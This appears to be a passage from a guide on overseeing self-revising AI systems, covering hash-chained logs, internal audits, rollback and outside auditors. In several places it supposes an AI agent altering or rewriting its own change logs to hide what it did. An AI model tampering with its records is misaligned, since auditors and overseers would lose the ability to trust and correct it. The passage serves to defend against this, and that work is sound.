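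### Keeping records where the system cannot change them

The simplest protection is to have a separate program write the records, under an account the agent cannot use. That program should only be able to add entries. Administrators can still make mistakes or give the agent too much access, so it helps if later changes to the records are easy to detect.

A hash does this. It is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash. In 1991, Haber and Stornetta proposed linking records in a chain, so that each one depends on the one before:

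hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

Each log entry has a hash calculated from that entry and the previous hash. If an agent alters entry 40 in a log of 100, hashes 40 to 100 no longer match. An agent that could rewrite the entire log could recalculate them all in less than a second. The company should therefore send the latest hash every day to someone outside, such as its auditor. The agent could still rewrite the log, but the new hashes would not match those the auditor already holds.

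The chain shows that nobody has altered an entry since the company sent out its hash, but not that the entry was true or that every change was recorded. To catch missing entries, the program that installs new models can reject any file whose hash is not in a complete record, and a daily check can compare the model in use with the latest record. The company should store personal data outside the chain and put only a hash of it inside, so that it can delete the data without breaking the chain.

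*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes production pipelines that work in much this way, automatically blocking an update whose origin nobody can verify. The review of 44 studies found many designs and prototypes for audit logs, records of origin and approval gates, but fewer tests in realistic production. The tools often covered isolated parts of the process and rarely connected a warning from a running model to that model's history and to the person responsible. The two reviewers often disagreed at first about which studies to include, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set. Even so, a company that wants the complete arrangement will probably have to assemble much of it itself.

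### Internal audit

The idea of auditing an AI system from design to release inside the company that builds it owes much to Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. They borrowed from aerospace, medicine and finance, where auditors rely on documents that engineers produce as they work. Their procedure has five stages:

1. Scoping sets out the system's purpose and the harm it could do.
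2. Mapping identifies the people involved and how the system was made.
3. Artifact collection gathers the documents that the developers should have produced.
4. Testing looks for failures, with most effort on the serious risks.
5. Reflection compares the results with the company's principles and leads to a plan for reducing the risks.

The third stage depends most on the change record. If the company has no record of the rejected supplier explanation, the auditor cannot tell whether anyone considered it, and the missing record counts as an audit finding. Raji and colleagues designed the procedure for use before launch, so auditors need to repeat at least the last three stages each time a deployed system revises its structure. They also recognised that internal auditors share their employer's interests. However, internal auditors get access to code and staff that outsiders seldom have.

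### Undoing a revision

A revision may have to be reversed because it met a withdrawal condition set during testing, or for a reason unrelated to its accuracy. Suppose version 2.0 of the pump model has worked well for two years, but the firm that supplies the water readings closes, so the company decides to return to version 1.4.

A reversal should begin by stopping the system from installing anything else, so that the old version does not change while people are restoring it. It should then restore the equation, the parameter values and the software environment together, along with every program adapted to the new version. For example, the company changed the formula in its repair-kit spreadsheet for version 2.0 to r_clean × (500 + 3 × 500), which gives 20 kits for 500 new pumps in each kind of water. If people restored only the model, the spreadsheet would show an error, because the old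 model has no parameter named r_clean. If the company had kept the name r, the formula would have used the old value of 2% and given 40 kits.

Restoring an agent's code does not restore its memory, its instructions or the tools it has written, and lessons it learned under the new version can continue to affect its behaviour. The company has to save and restore all of these, along with the code, as one version.

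Before the old version takes over, someone should run it on a fixed set of pumps and check that its forecasts match those stored with the original. It is best to rehearse this before the new version goes live, when a failed restoration does no harm.

#### When the old file does not bring back the old situation

The restored model may match its stored forecasts and still be wrong, because the pumps have changed. Under version 2.0, the crew moved its servicing from clean-water pumps to corrosive-water pumps. Suppose this halved the failure rate in corrosive water to 1.5%, while the rate in clean water at first stayed at 1%. Ignoring ageing, the 1,000 pumps then had about 12.5 failures a year instead of 20.

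After the reversal, the crew returns to its old routine. The corrosive-water pumps again fail at a rate of 3%, or 15 a year. The clean-water pumps have missed two years of servicing. If this raises their failure rate to 2% until the crew catches up, another 10 will fail each year, for a total of 25. Version 1.4 forecasts 20 because it has no variable for missed servicing.

The problem gets worse if version 1.4 resumes its monthly re-estimates. It would estimate a failure rate of 1.25% from the last two years of the log and forecast 12.5 failures, half the real number. The log is accurate, but it describes pumps that the crew maintained according to a different model.

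To prevent this, the company should label every repair record with the version that guided the work. It can then re-estimate version 1.4 from records made before version 2.0, or from pumps whose servicing did not change. It should also keep the newer records, which are its best evidence on how much servicing helps. Until the crew has caught up on clean-water pumps, a person should add the expected extra failures by hand and note this in the change record for the reversal.

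#### Repairing other models

Restoring version 1.4 does not change any other models that were trained on version 2.0's output. If the company trained a spare-parts model on version 2.0's forecasts, for example, that model's parameters still reflect them. The company has to retrain the spare-parts model or restore a version from before it was trained on those forecasts. For a large neural network, removing the influence of particular training data without retraining is difficult and hard to verify, so restoring the earlier version is usually safer.

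If the spare-parts model feeds a budget model, the company should repair the spare-parts model first, because retraining the budget model before then would copy the old errors back into it. The company can work out this order if each change record lists the model versions used. OSFI's inventory field for dependencies also helps, and OSFI expects institutions to monitor the downstream effects of retiring a model.

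The contamination can spread to other organisations. Suppose the company shared its two years of records, 25 failures in 2,000 pump-years, with a pool in which other operators had 115 failures in 4,600 pump-years. The others' rate is 2.5%, but the combined rate is 2.1%. An operator that used the combined rate but didn't service its pumps the same way would plan for too few failures. The company has to tell the pool which records to exclude or label, but it can't force anyone to recalculate.

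Some effects can't be reversed. The company cannot get back the money it spent replacing pumps early, or prevent a flood that has already happened. A reviewer should know about such effects before approving the revision, so the "way back" field should list them alongside the file to restore.

### Outside auditors

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors. An annual audit can examine past changes to a system, but neither measure by itself ensures that an auditor is present when the system changes.

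A system that re-estimates its parameters monthly goes through 12 versions between annual audits. At the pace of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent would go through about 2,000 rounds of self-editing in the same year. A company could install a harmful revision in February and withdraw it in October, and the auditor would then examine a sound model in December. The auditor would learn of the revision only from the change records and logs, and a company that kept its logs for six months would have deleted those from the spring.

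An outside auditor can check these changes by picking versions at random from the full list, including withdrawn ones, and asking the company to reconstruct them. The auditor needs to receive the log's hashes throughout the year, because a company that first hands over its log in December could have rewritten it in November.
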